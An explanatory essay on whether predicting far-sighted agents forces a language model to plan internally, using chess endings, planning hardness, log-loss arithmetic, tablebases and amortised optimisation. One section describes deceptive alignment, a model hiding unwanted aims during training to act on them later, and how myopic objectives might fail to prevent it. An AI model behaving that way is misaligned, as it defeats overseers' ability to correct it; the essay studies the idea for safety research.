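# Does predicting goal-directed agents require long-horizon planning inside the predictor?

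## The claim and the different meanings of "myopic"

Large language models start out as predictors of text. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of existing writing, adjusting it to give high probability to whatever comes next. Much of that writing records people pursuing goals, such as chess players, engineers, lawyers and mathematicians. To predict them well, the network has to anticipate choices they made for the sake of much later results.

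Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about what a network needs in order to predict goal-directed agents. Some argue that the network must itself plan ahead, and that it would then lose the short-sightedness that made prediction look like a safe training goal. Others answer that stored knowledge of what good choices look like can be enough, or that planning in order to make a prediction doesn't give the network aims of its own. The *predictor* is the system trained to assign probabilities to what comes next in existing data, and the *target* is the agent whose words or actions it predicts.

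In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, janus briefly describes the view that planning is unavoidable. ("LLM" stands for large language model, and "myopic" means short-sighted.) According to janus, many researchers believe that the cognitive structures needed to predict the answers to "hard consequentialist problems" will "fundamentally be non-myopic, especially if ...". Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which people train and use it.

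The only support given alongside the sentence is a link labelled "Some examples", with no researcher named and no argument set out. The post appeared under the name janus but also thanks janus as a reviewer. According to a closing note, GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, wrote most of the wording from a human's ideas, and that person then endorsed the wording as accurate. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into a single word such as "fundamentally". The claim deserves attention because the reasoning behind it is natural, and chess illustrates that reasoning well.

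### Predicting one chess move

The predictor's task, as Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, puts it, is to place as much probability as possible on the next token, for all the text on the Internet. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers measure success by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that actually came next:

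loss = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

A predictor's loss is 0.22 if it gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, and 3.0 if it gives that token a probability of only 0.05. Training adds up these losses over every position in every document and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

Suppose the text is the record of a chess game that has reached an ending with only kings and pawns. White has pawns on a5, b5 and c5, and Black has pawns facing them on a7, b7 and c7. Both kings are at the other edge of the board, too far away to interfere, and White is to move. A strong player pushes the middle pawn to b6, where Black can take it. If Black takes with the a-pawn, White pushes the c-pawn to c6. Once Black's b-pawn captures it, no black pawn can stop White's a-pawn, which advances to a6, a7 and a8 and becomes a queen on White's fifth move. If Black makes the first capture with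 the c-pawn instead, the mirror-image moves work for White. If Black doesn't capture, White gets a queen even sooner.

Looking only one move ahead, the push to b6 just gives away a pawn; its value comes from the moves that follow. A consequentialist problem is one like this, where the right next step depends on the later outcomes it leads to. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of a consequentialist chess program that searches far ahead and picks its moves by their expected results. The entry also describes "backward chaining", in which a reasoner starts from the desired outcome and repeatedly asks what would bring it about until the answer is an action available now. In the pawn ending, White needs an open path to get a queen on a8. Opening that path takes two captures by Black, which require two offers by White, starting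 with b6. *Look-ahead* is computing possible later steps at the time of prediction in order to determine the present one.

The predictor has to predict the move this player made, which may not be the best one. Suppose that seven in ten players who reach the position find b6, and treat all other moves as a single outcome. The predictor then gets its lowest average loss, about 0.61, by giving b6 a probability of exactly 0.7. If it overestimated the players' skill and gave b6 a probability of 0.95, its average loss would rise to about 0.93. For beginners, the best probability might be 0.1. The claim is therefore most convincing for strong players, because their moves depend closely on the consequences, and a predictor that misses the consequences will often miss the move.

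### Computation and objective

Whether a good predictor of chess masters can be myopic depends on what "myopic" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different properties.

*Myopic computation* represents nothing beyond the next step. janus calls this cognitive myopia and argues that training on text pushes against it, since thinking about the future improves the prediction of the present. janus's example is chess, where an efficient way to find the best move probably involves working out the opponent's replies several moves deep. We would have to study mechanisms, not just the training task, to know whether there are other ways to find the move.

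One example is the choice between "a" and "an" in English. In 2022 a reader debated it with two researchers who were testing fine-tuned language models for non-myopic behaviour. After "The animal in the cage is", the next word will often be "a" or "an", depending on the sound that begins the word after it. A model with no guess about that later word can do no better than use the general frequency of the two articles. The reader tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, on descriptions of zoo animals. After a description of a fierce orange predator from India, the model favoured "a", which fits "tiger". When forced to continue from "an", it produced "Indian tiger". For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, it split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an" and produced "orangutan" after either one. The reader attributed this nearly even split to writers' own uncertainty about the article. The reader concluded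 that GPT-3 infers the later noun in order to choose the earlier article, and so is not myopic.

The test was informal. The two descriptions differed in more than the animal, and the reader conceded that word statistics alone might have influenced the choice of article, without any inference about the noun. The researchers still accepted that the model was probably inferring the noun, but denied that this counted against myopia as they had defined it. In their sense, a model is myopic if everything it computes serves to lower the loss on the next token alone. Guessing "orangutan" fits this definition because it helps to predict "an". To be non-myopic, the model would have to give up some accuracy on the article to do better on the noun.

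Both sides were right, but about different properties. The reader had evidence against myopic computation, while the researchers were defending a *myopic objective*, which counts only the accuracy of the present prediction. A predictor with such an objective can still look ahead. It could work through all five moves of the pawn ending, use them to set the probability of b6, and then discard them.

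Ordinary language models are not trained on a strictly myopic objective either. They are transformers, a type of network that computes intermediate results for each token and can use them in later predictions. Training therefore shapes how a model processes an early token partly to improve its predictions of much later ones. janus points to an interpretability study known as ROME, which found that models retrieve facts about a subject as soon as its name appears. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower", it already begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". This prepares the model for later predictions, but it is much simpler than weighing one possible future against another.

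Such preparation can cost accuracy on the present token, but only because networks have limited capacity, as Caspar Oesterheld explained with a toy model in a comment under janus's post. Without that limit there would be nothing to trade. The log probability of two tokens in sequence is the sum of two terms,

ln p(x₁, x₂) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁),

and a perfect predictor of each token in turn is thereby a perfect predictor of the pair.

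Blocking the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier processing removes the incentive to prepare. The post describes an informal trial of this at Conjecture, a London AI company, with four ordinary and four modified transformers of between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The modification reduced performance slightly at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The post gives no figures and says the trial should not be treated as strong evidence, but the trend is plausible because a larger network can benefit more from work done in advance.

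### Effects of the output, and other episodes

Neither property determines whether the predictor takes account of the effects of its own output. A system is *consequence-blind* if it ignores those effects. The opposite is *steering*, which means choosing an output for its effect on what happens later, at the expense of present accuracy. If chess games became easier to predict once the queens were off the board, a steering predictor would overstate the chance of a queen exchange to try to bring about an easier game. This can't work with a fixed collection of game records, because the next move in the file is the one the player made, whatever probability the predictor gave it. The overstatement only increases the loss. For this reason, janus holds that prediction training on human text is consequence-blind in theory, even though it rewards thinking about the future and counts accuracy over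 whole documents.

This reasoning holds only if the training data do not depend on the predictor. It weakens when developers train on text written by language models, and it fails when they train a model on the results of its own output. A later comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this point about o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. OpenAI trained o1 on chains of written reasoning, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Each token o1 writes becomes input to its later computation, so its choice of token has effects that influence its training. Leading developers now add this kind of training after the prediction stage. Taken strictly, the claim about predictors covers only the prediction stage.

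A consequence-blind predictor will also reproduce its target's scheming. If the target is a power-hungry politician, it will predict power-hungry acts that serve the politician's ends. This makes consequence-blindness hard to test from outside. A commenter under *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS* observed that a model might behave non-myopically because it is simulating an agent who cares about consequences, and knew of no reliable way to tell such a simulation from the model's own behaviour.

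The remaining property is *indifference to other episodes*. An episode is one self-contained stretch of training or use, such as a single document, game or conversation. *Open Problems in Myopia* gives the example of a button that earns an agent a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode's reward presses the button, while one that adds up its rewards across episodes does not. Indifference to other episodes is a much weaker property than a myopic objective. A chess program may place no value on later games and still sacrifice a pawn now to gain a queen five moves later.

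A few simple systems show how freely the four properties combine.

| System | Computes beyond the next step | Objective counts later steps | Takes account of its output's effects | Counts other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of how often one word follows another | No | No | No | No |
| Network that searches ahead, trained to predict only the first move of recorded chess puzzles | Yes | No | No | No |
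| Transformer trained on whole documents | Probably, to some extent | Yes | No | No |
| Network that reinforcement learning trained to win at chess, but that picks moves by recognising patterns | No | Yes | Only through training | No |
| Program that searches for moves to win the current game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent that leaves the button alone for the sake of the next episode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

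Of the two trained chess networks, one looks many moves ahead although its objective covers only the present move, while the other never looks ahead although its objective covers the whole game. How far ahead a system computes is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead its objective extends, and vice versa.

### Why safety researchers care

Interest in myopia comes mostly from worry about *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned model has aims its developers would not want, and it behaves well in training so that training will not change those aims and it can act on them later. Hubinger and a co-author suggest viewing this deception as giving up reward now for reward later. A system whose objective ends with the present step has no reason to do that. The strategy also requires situational awareness, because the model must know that it is in training and that training will end.

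The button example shows two ways a short objective can still fail as a safeguard. In the first, the agent in each episode knows that its predecessors and successors reason exactly as it does. If all of them press, each gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If none of them press, each gets 0. An agent that counts only its own episode might therefore refrain, because its restraint is evidence that its predecessor refrained too. In the second, the rules change so that pressing gives −10 to every agent after the thousandth episode, and the agent is unsure which episode it is in. It will refrain if it thinks the chance that it is one of those later agents is more than one in ten. Hubinger and his co-author conclude that the current understanding of myopia is incomplete.

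janus places some hope in predictors with myopic computation or consequence-blindness. A system with either property should have no instrumental reason to gather power or resist shutdown. If the claim about consequentialist problems is correct, no good predictor of strong targets has myopic computation, and safety has to rest on the other properties. Those are primarily properties of the training process, and the trained network need not share them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related distinction for a general audience: the system is trained to predict the next token, but that does not determine how it thinks. Training might, for example, produce a learned optimiser, a network that searches among options by some internal criterion, and that criterion might cover outcomes further in the future than the training objective does.

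The claim therefore combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the predictor must plan. To give b6 a high probability, it may have to work through the captures and the race to a8, or it may do as well with a *stored evaluation*. This is an estimate of how good a situation is in the long run, learned from many similar endings in the training data and used without look-ahead. The second question is whether planning, where it occurs, gives the predictor aims. A search that produces a probability for White's next move may have no purpose beyond that prediction. Deceptive alignment would require the search to serve a further goal, and for this the claim depends mostly on its clause about situational awareness, since a chess position alone gives the predictor nothing outside the game to plan for.

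## Why predicting an agent can be as hard as solving its problem

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text is a different task from writing it and can take much more ability. He rejects the view, which some people find reassuring, that a language model trained to copy human writing should end up no more capable than the people it copies. On that view, a predictor of chess masters needs at most a master's skill. His examples support his point well, but few of them involve an agent with distant goals.

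### Text that is easier to write than to predict

The simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. One line might read "8051, 83, 97". The writer picks 83 and 97 and multiplies them. The predictor gets 8051 first and has to factor it to predict 83. Dividing 8051 by 83 then gives 97, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the first prime. With very large primes the factoring becomes impractical, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT model to manage it.

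His second example works the same way. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled string and is, by design, easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, the predictor has to reverse each hash to predict the text that follows.

Neither list records anyone pursuing a goal over time, and the results section of a scientific paper mostly doesn't either. The researchers planned the experiment, but the results they recorded depended on nature. The predictor has to anticipate those results from the description of the method.

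In several later versions of the argument, the target also observes and records. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has one example. A medical report breaks off just before the level of ammonia in a patient's blood. The doctor only has to write down the measurement, while the model has to predict it from the symptoms. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, but the next word is "normal". Its loss is 1.61, when it would have been 0.36 for "elevated", and training shifts its parameters slightly towards whatever favoured "normal".

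Another page on the If Anyone Builds It site, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, describes a hypothetical model that has read only texts from before 1602 and must predict the positions of Mars in Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that found them would predict his journal better. The page, from early 2025, says that language models of the time seemed to fall short of this, and cites studies in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. So training can reward a discovery that the model fails to make. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from mid-2026, gives the example of doctors who record the course of a disease they don't understand. It concludes only that the intelligence of the human writers sets no clear ceiling on the model's.

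These cases call for scientific inference. The case in Yudkowsky's post closest to a consequentialist problem is text that someone crafted over hours or days. A person may spend an hour on the words of a rap battle, but GPT-4 has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky puts loosely at 200 serial steps. Writing the rap resembles a consequentialist problem because the rapper picks the early words of a line so that it can end on the right rhyme, and may rewrite the opening after finishing the end, so the first words on the page depend on decisions about much later ones. Long effort alone wouldn't make the problem consequentialist, since someone can spend days copying figures into a table.

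*next token prediction is a misleading term*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, gives a clearer example. A spy wants to drive through a foreign city without attracting attention. Copying how often other cars turn left or right helps a little, but to be convincing, the spy has to make turns that fit a route to some destination, because other drivers choose their turns that way.

Suppose a predictor is watching a driver who takes the best route to a destination the predictor doesn't know. The turns so far suggest a 60% chance that the driver is going to the station and a 40% chance of the airport. The best route to the station goes left at the next junction, and the best route to the airport goes right. To give "left" the correct probability of 60%, the predictor has to work out both routes, although the driver worked out only one. Predicting a planner whose goal is unknown can therefore require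 more planning than the planner does.

The same post mentions a similar-looking case, a detective novel that ends by naming the murderer. Although the novelist planned the whole book around the ending, a predictor that has reached the last page needs only the earlier clues to predict the name. Look-ahead would be useful earlier in the book, for predicting which clue the novelist plants next.

### From planning to next-step prediction

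Miessler quotes Yudkowsky in a newsletter as saying that any well-posed problem is "isomorphic to 'predict the next token of the answer'", meaning that the two have the same structure. For planning, a short argument makes this connection exact.

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a set of actions, rules for when each action is possible and what it changes, a goal, and a limit of n steps. Suppose that the target, whenever such a problem has a solution, writes a valid plan of at most n steps. Suppose too that we have an exact predictor of this target, a program that gives the true probability of every possible next step. We can then use the predictor to plan:

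1. Give it the problem and take the step it rates most probable.
2. Add that step to the text and ask for the next one.
3. Stop when the steps so far reach the goal, or after n steps.

The target writes only valid plans, so each step we take continues at least one valid plan. After at most n calls to the predictor, we have a complete plan. If the problem has no solution, the steps won't reach the goal, which is easy to check. An exact predictor of this target therefore lets us solve the planning problem with at most n predictions and a check. If planning is hard, at least some of those predictions must be hard too.

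Bounded-length planning can be hard. Suppose a map has 30 towns with roads between some of them, and the task is to start in a given town and visit all the others in 29 steps, each a drive to a neighbouring town. There are just enough steps, so the route can't pass through any town twice. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give us one for every problem in NP. Bounded-length planning is NP-hard because it includes the route problem as a special case. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no quick predictor of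 our target can be exact on every map.

Assuming a target that always finds the route can be realistic, because a puzzle-setter can produce such text without any search. The setter draws the route first, adds misleading roads afterwards, and prints the map above the answer. As with the list of primes, the writer starts from the solution, but the predictor has to work from the problem, so it may face a hard planning problem that the writer never solved.

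When a target solves the problem by thinking, the predictor can also repeat that thinking, if it has the same information and knows enough about how the target thinks. The prediction then needs no more computation than the target used. Prediction becomes much harder than the target's own task when the target has something the predictor lacks, such as the answer, a laboratory result or several more hours.

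The argument also applies, though less neatly, to predictors that are only approximately right. The probability that a predictor gives to a whole plan is the product of the probabilities it gives to the steps, which equals e^(−total loss). If a plan has 20 steps and the average loss is 0.1 per step, the total loss is 2, so drawing each step at random from the predictor's probabilities reproduces the plan about once in seven attempts. With an average loss of 1 per step, it reproduces the plan about once in 485 million attempts. A very good predictor of successful planners can therefore be used to plan, but a mediocre one may be useless for planning.

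### What the hardness result leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a quick method that works on every map, but many maps are easy. For example, a town with only one road has to come at the start or end of the route. The chess positions and business plans in a body of text are not the hardest possible ones either, because people had to deal with them.

A system may do tolerably well even where perfect prediction is out of reach. A comment on Yudkowsky's post describes rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time. If training produced a system that won a third of its games, we could infer very little about that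 system from the difficulty of perfect play.

The result also concerns how much computation the predictor needs, not what form it takes. A predictor could find the route through the 30 towns by trying out possible continuations, which is look-ahead in the ordinary sense. It could instead use a method that counts walks through different subsets of the towns and never follows a single route to its end. In principle it could even look up the first step in a table. There are about 10^131 ways to lay out roads between 30 towns, too many for any table, but a table might cover the maps that occur in the data. In chess, stored evaluations could replace much of the look-ahead. So even if the answer takes a lot of computation, a separate argument is needed to show that the predictor looks ahead, and some of the computation may have happened during training.

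The result also doesn't guarantee that training produces a good predictor. A transformer can do only so much computation in a single pass, which limits the problems it can solve without generating intermediate steps. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) also argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that on certain tasks, the usual training method, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor.

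Finally, the proof doesn't show whether the predictor has aims. In the procedure above, we supply the goal, query the predictor for each step and decide when to stop. The proof would hold even if the predictor were an enormous printed table, which has no aims.

### How much training rewards a deep move

What the hardness result can't tell us is how strongly training pushes a network towards solving such problems. For that we need the log loss. Suppose a chess master reaches a position with a winning move that only a deep calculation reveals, and that masters play this move 90% of the time in such positions. One predictor finds the move and gives it a probability of 0.9. Another misses it and gives it 0.05. If we treat all other moves as a single outcome, their expected losses are

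finds the move: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

misses the move: −0.9 ln 0.05 − 0.1 ln 0.95 ≈ 2.70

The difference of about 2.4 nats is large for a single token (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). But if only one token in 1,000 is like this, the average gain over the whole text is about 0.0024 nats per token.

The same quantity measures how far a predictor can compress a text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability is the least number of bits needed to encode that token for someone who has the same predictor. By this measure, finding the deep move saves about 3.4 bits each time, or about 430 bytes in a million-token text with 1,000 such moves.

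OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that log-perplexity (average log loss) on the company's own evaluation text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these figures are in nats per token, a gain of 0.0024 is 3% of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. About thirty gains of that size, each in a different kind of hard text, would add up to the whole improvement.

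OpenAI also links the recent fall in loss to new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This fits the idea that a small average gain can hide a large gain on a few difficult tokens, but the evidence is loose. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite being almost three years apart, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after the prediction stage. The scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text it uses for evaluation.

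In general text, deep chess moves are far rarer than one token in 1,000, but hard steps of every kind, including those in proofs, programs and legal arguments, might together reach that share. In a collection of master games, the share of deep moves could be much higher. If it is one in 20, the average gain is about 0.12 nats per move, fifty times the gain at one in 1,000. Training only on chess therefore rewards a network much more strongly for finding deep moves than training on the whole Internet does.

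A predictor can also stay uncertain and accept the resulting prediction loss. It can narrow down the move with less computation than finding it would take, for example by recognising that the position calls for a sacrifice without working out which one is correct.

| What the predictor manages | Probability it gives the deep move | Expected loss (nats) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
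| Misses the move | 0.05 | 2.70 | 0% |
| Narrows the choice to about five moves | 0.2 | 1.47 | 52% |
| Narrows the choice to two moves | 0.5 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Finds the move | 0.9 | 0.33 | 100% |

A network may be able to shortlist two moves from experience of similar positions, and that shortlist secures 85% of the gain. Full calculation adds only the last 15%, so training may well use the network's limited capacity for something else first. The incentive to solve the problem completely never disappears, but it weakens as methods that need less computation improve.

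### Kulveit on difficulty, Christiano on copied reasoning

Yudkowsky ends his post with a stronger claim, that the task GPT models are trained on is harder than being a human. In a comment, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that the task has no ceiling at human level but disputes that it is harder. He argues that human brains also work to reduce prediction error, on sensory input. He mentions a friend who analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle, which required a human brain to form a predictive model of a vast number of particle collisions. If there is no limit on how well one has to perform, he argues, both tasks require understanding everything that anyone could understand. Astral Codex Ten draws a similar parallel between language models and the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input.

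Kulveit argues that we can compare the difficulty of two tasks only after fixing a standard of performance, and that even then there may be no clear ranking. Humans predict their sensory input well enough to live as humans, which GPT-4 can't do, but GPT-4 predicts text better than they do. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the argument that a model can't become smarter than the text it learns from. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that the post conflates two claims: that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and that being a human isn't enough to solve it. The second claim is true, and it is the only one that matters for predicting agents.

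Kulveit's other objection, which is more relevant to planning, is that we can infer little about what a system will learn from what its loss function would reward. People would gain a great deal by predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but they can't. A real predictor has to use its limited computation where it reduces error most.

Kulveit applies this to one of Yudkowsky's examples, predicting human mistakes. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make, without having to be as error-prone herself. Kulveit replies that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produced it, while random errors are hardly worth trying to predict. For example, a chess player who always looks exactly two moves ahead will walk into traps that are three moves deep. A predictor that runs the same two-move search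 will predict the blunder without detecting the trap, so in this case it needs the same look-ahead as the player.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that GPT models are best thought of as predictors, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting it. The loss function leaves this question open. In the second case, the model has learned to copy the steps of human reasoning, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when a person takes them.

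Christiano suggests comparing how well a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly with how well it does by predicting the words of a person who is thinking through, step by step, what will happen next. The better the second method does, the more of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He expected each method to be better in some respects, because a model also has a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. A near-perfect predictor would gain little from the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone built one, so the question remains empirical.

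For chess, the answer depends on what the text contains. An annotated record of the pawn ending might spell out the whole line that starts with b6. If the annotation comes before the move, the predictor can follow it one short inference at a time, and the look-ahead is already in the text when the predictor reaches the move. A bare game record contains only the moves, so the predictor has to get from the position to b6 within a single pass, whether by look-ahead or in some other way.

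## How stored evaluations can replace look-ahead

Stored evaluations are the main alternative to look-ahead and the basis of the strongest objection to the claim that predicting far-sighted agents requires planning. According to a result in reinforcement learning theory, an agent with exact stored values can choose perfectly by comparing only its options for the next step.

### Why one step can be enough

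*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes an agent that receives a numerical reward after every action. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The chapter calls an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because its objective counts only the next reward.

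The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on, given some way of acting. The optimal value, v*, is the highest expected return that any way of acting can achieve. If every action has a certain result, optimal values satisfy the equation

v*(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ v*(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. With uncertain results, the bracket becomes an average over them. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and *MDP Basics*, a set of lecture notes, explains that discounting guarantees it a single solution. An agent that has v* simply takes the action with the largest bracket. It doesn't need to consider the step after that, because v*(s′) already includes the effect of all later steps.

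A maze makes this concrete. Take a grid of 10 by 10 cells with thin walls between some of them, and give a reward of −1 for each step until the exit, without discounting. The optimal value of a cell is then minus its distance from the exit along the shortest route, and the equation becomes

d(cell) = 1 + the smallest d among the cells one step away, with d(exit) = 0.

Suppose a wall runs between the fifth and sixth rows, with its only gap in the first column. The exit is in the sixth row, tenth column, and a walker stands directly across the wall from it, in the fifth row, tenth column. The shortest route goes nine steps left, one through the gap and nine back to the right, so the walker's distance is 19. The cell to the left has a distance of 18 and the cell on the side away from the wall has a distance of 20, so the walker should go left, even though this at first leads away from the exit.

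The walker can find this step by comparing 18 with 20, without tracing the route. Each step chosen this way reduces the distance by one, so the walker reaches the exit after 19 steps, which is by definition the length of the shortest route. The same method works from every other cell, so one hundred stored distances are enough to find a shortest route from anywhere in the maze. Each distance is below 128 and fits in seven bits, so all of them fit in 700 bits.

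Comparing neighbouring cells still involves looking one step ahead. Storing a value for each action in each cell, rather than one value per cell, removes that step. *Optimal Value Functions*, a reader's notes on the same textbook, describes these action-values as a cache of the results of all one-step searches. The maze needs at most 400 of them. We could also store only the best direction for each cell instead of the values, which takes two bits per cell.

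A predictor can use any of these tables, and can give the best step a lower probability if the target sometimes takes a wrong turn.

### Chess endings solved by lookup

Chess players have had tables of this kind for decades. An endgame tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. Programs build it by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game:

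1. List every position with the given pieces and mark those that are checkmate.
2. Mark as won every position in which the player to move can reach a position already marked as lost for the opponent.
3. Mark as lost every position in which all the player's moves lead to positions already marked as won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

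Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the builder needs the tables for those positions first. A player with the finished table looks up the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result.

Complete chess endgame tables exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, or roughly 0.35 bits per position. In the longest case, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, 517 by each side, before White makes a winning capture. White's first move in that sequence depends on consequences too distant for a person to work out, but finding it takes no more lookups than finding a mate in one.

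Tables now also cover some positions with eight pieces. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess server Lichess, describes 63 tebibytes of tables for positions in which at least one white and one black pawn block each other on the same file. Such positions make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in practice. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports a win in these tables that takes 584 moves, although in a real game the defender could claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

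The pawn ending in which White wins with b6 has eight pieces and three pairs of opposed pawns, so it belongs to this set. A program can look up that b6 wins without following the captures or the race to a8. The tables also contain an ending from the ninth game of the 1984 match between Karpov and Kasparov. Lichess notes that analysts took about thirty years to establish that moving the bishop to h1 was the only way to draw, which a lookup now shows in a moment.

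But each added piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred, and a game starts with 32 pieces. Lichess doesn't expect even the full eight-piece tables soon. A tablebase would also be a poor predictor of people, who don't find 517-move wins. To predict people, a system has to store what players of a given strength tend to do. Exact tables prove that a predictor doesn't have to look ahead just because the horizon is long, but they can't show how it would handle a position nobody has stored.

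### Direct and amortised optimisation

A neural network can learn a function from examples and apply it to new situations, so it doesn't have to store each situation separately. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes this from searching for a solution from scratch each time.

In *direct optimisation*, the system works out the best response when it meets the problem. For example, a chess program can build a tree of possible moves and replies, and search it more deeply if given more time. In *amortised optimisation*, the system learns from a collection of problems paired with good solutions, and afterwards maps each new problem straight to an answer. The name comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Collecting the solutions and training on them takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over all later uses, each of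 which takes little computation.

In symbols, for a problem x, a candidate answer y and a cost C,

direct: find the y that minimises C(x, y)

amortised: find the parameters φ that minimise the average error of f_φ(x) over stored pairs (x, y*)

The direct method minimises an objective each time it is used. The amortised method does its minimising during training, and its error measures how closely it matches the stored answers y*, which may not be the best possible. With unlimited computation, the direct method finds the best solution, while the amortised method finds the best estimate of the solution given its data. Training on text to reduce log loss is amortised optimisation in this sense.

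Many systems combine stored evaluations with look-ahead. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned estimates to choose which moves its search should examine and to judge how good the resulting positions were. Millidge thinks people work similarly, acting mostly out of habit but planning when a task is new and important enough.

Millidge expects amortised systems to be safer because their behaviour should stay close to their training data, whereas a direct optimiser with enough computation can depart from its past behaviour without limit. One commenter objects that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution of data, so the description doesn't make a system benign. This objection is fair, because a network could imitate harmful behaviour from its data, and training could produce a direct optimiser inside it. Millidge accepts that training could do this but thinks a fixed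 number of layers would make a powerful internal search difficult. Another commenter doubts that anyone knows enough about what such networks can compute to be confident of this.

### Strong chess from an engine's evaluations

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known test of how far amortised optimisation can go in chess. The researchers took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. For each legal move in each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. These 15.3 billion estimates, called action-values, would have taken a single machine 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to compute.

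They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to reproduce these estimates. The network receives a position and a move, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains Stockfish's estimate of the winning percentage. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected percentage, without building a tree of moves and replies.

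The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions that programs play on, ratings from the two groups are hard to compare, and programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. A tournament among the programs gives a better comparison with Stockfish and shows how much search adds to the chess systems AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero.

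| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

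The transformer is 412 Elo points behind the engine that supplied its labels. By the standard rating formula, it would score about 9% against that engine, counting a draw as half a point. Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. Stored evaluations are enough for very strong play, but look-ahead still helps a great deal against a strong opponent. The difference is smaller on puzzles, and prediction is more like solving puzzles than winning games, because log loss depends on how often and how confidently the predictor finds the target's move.

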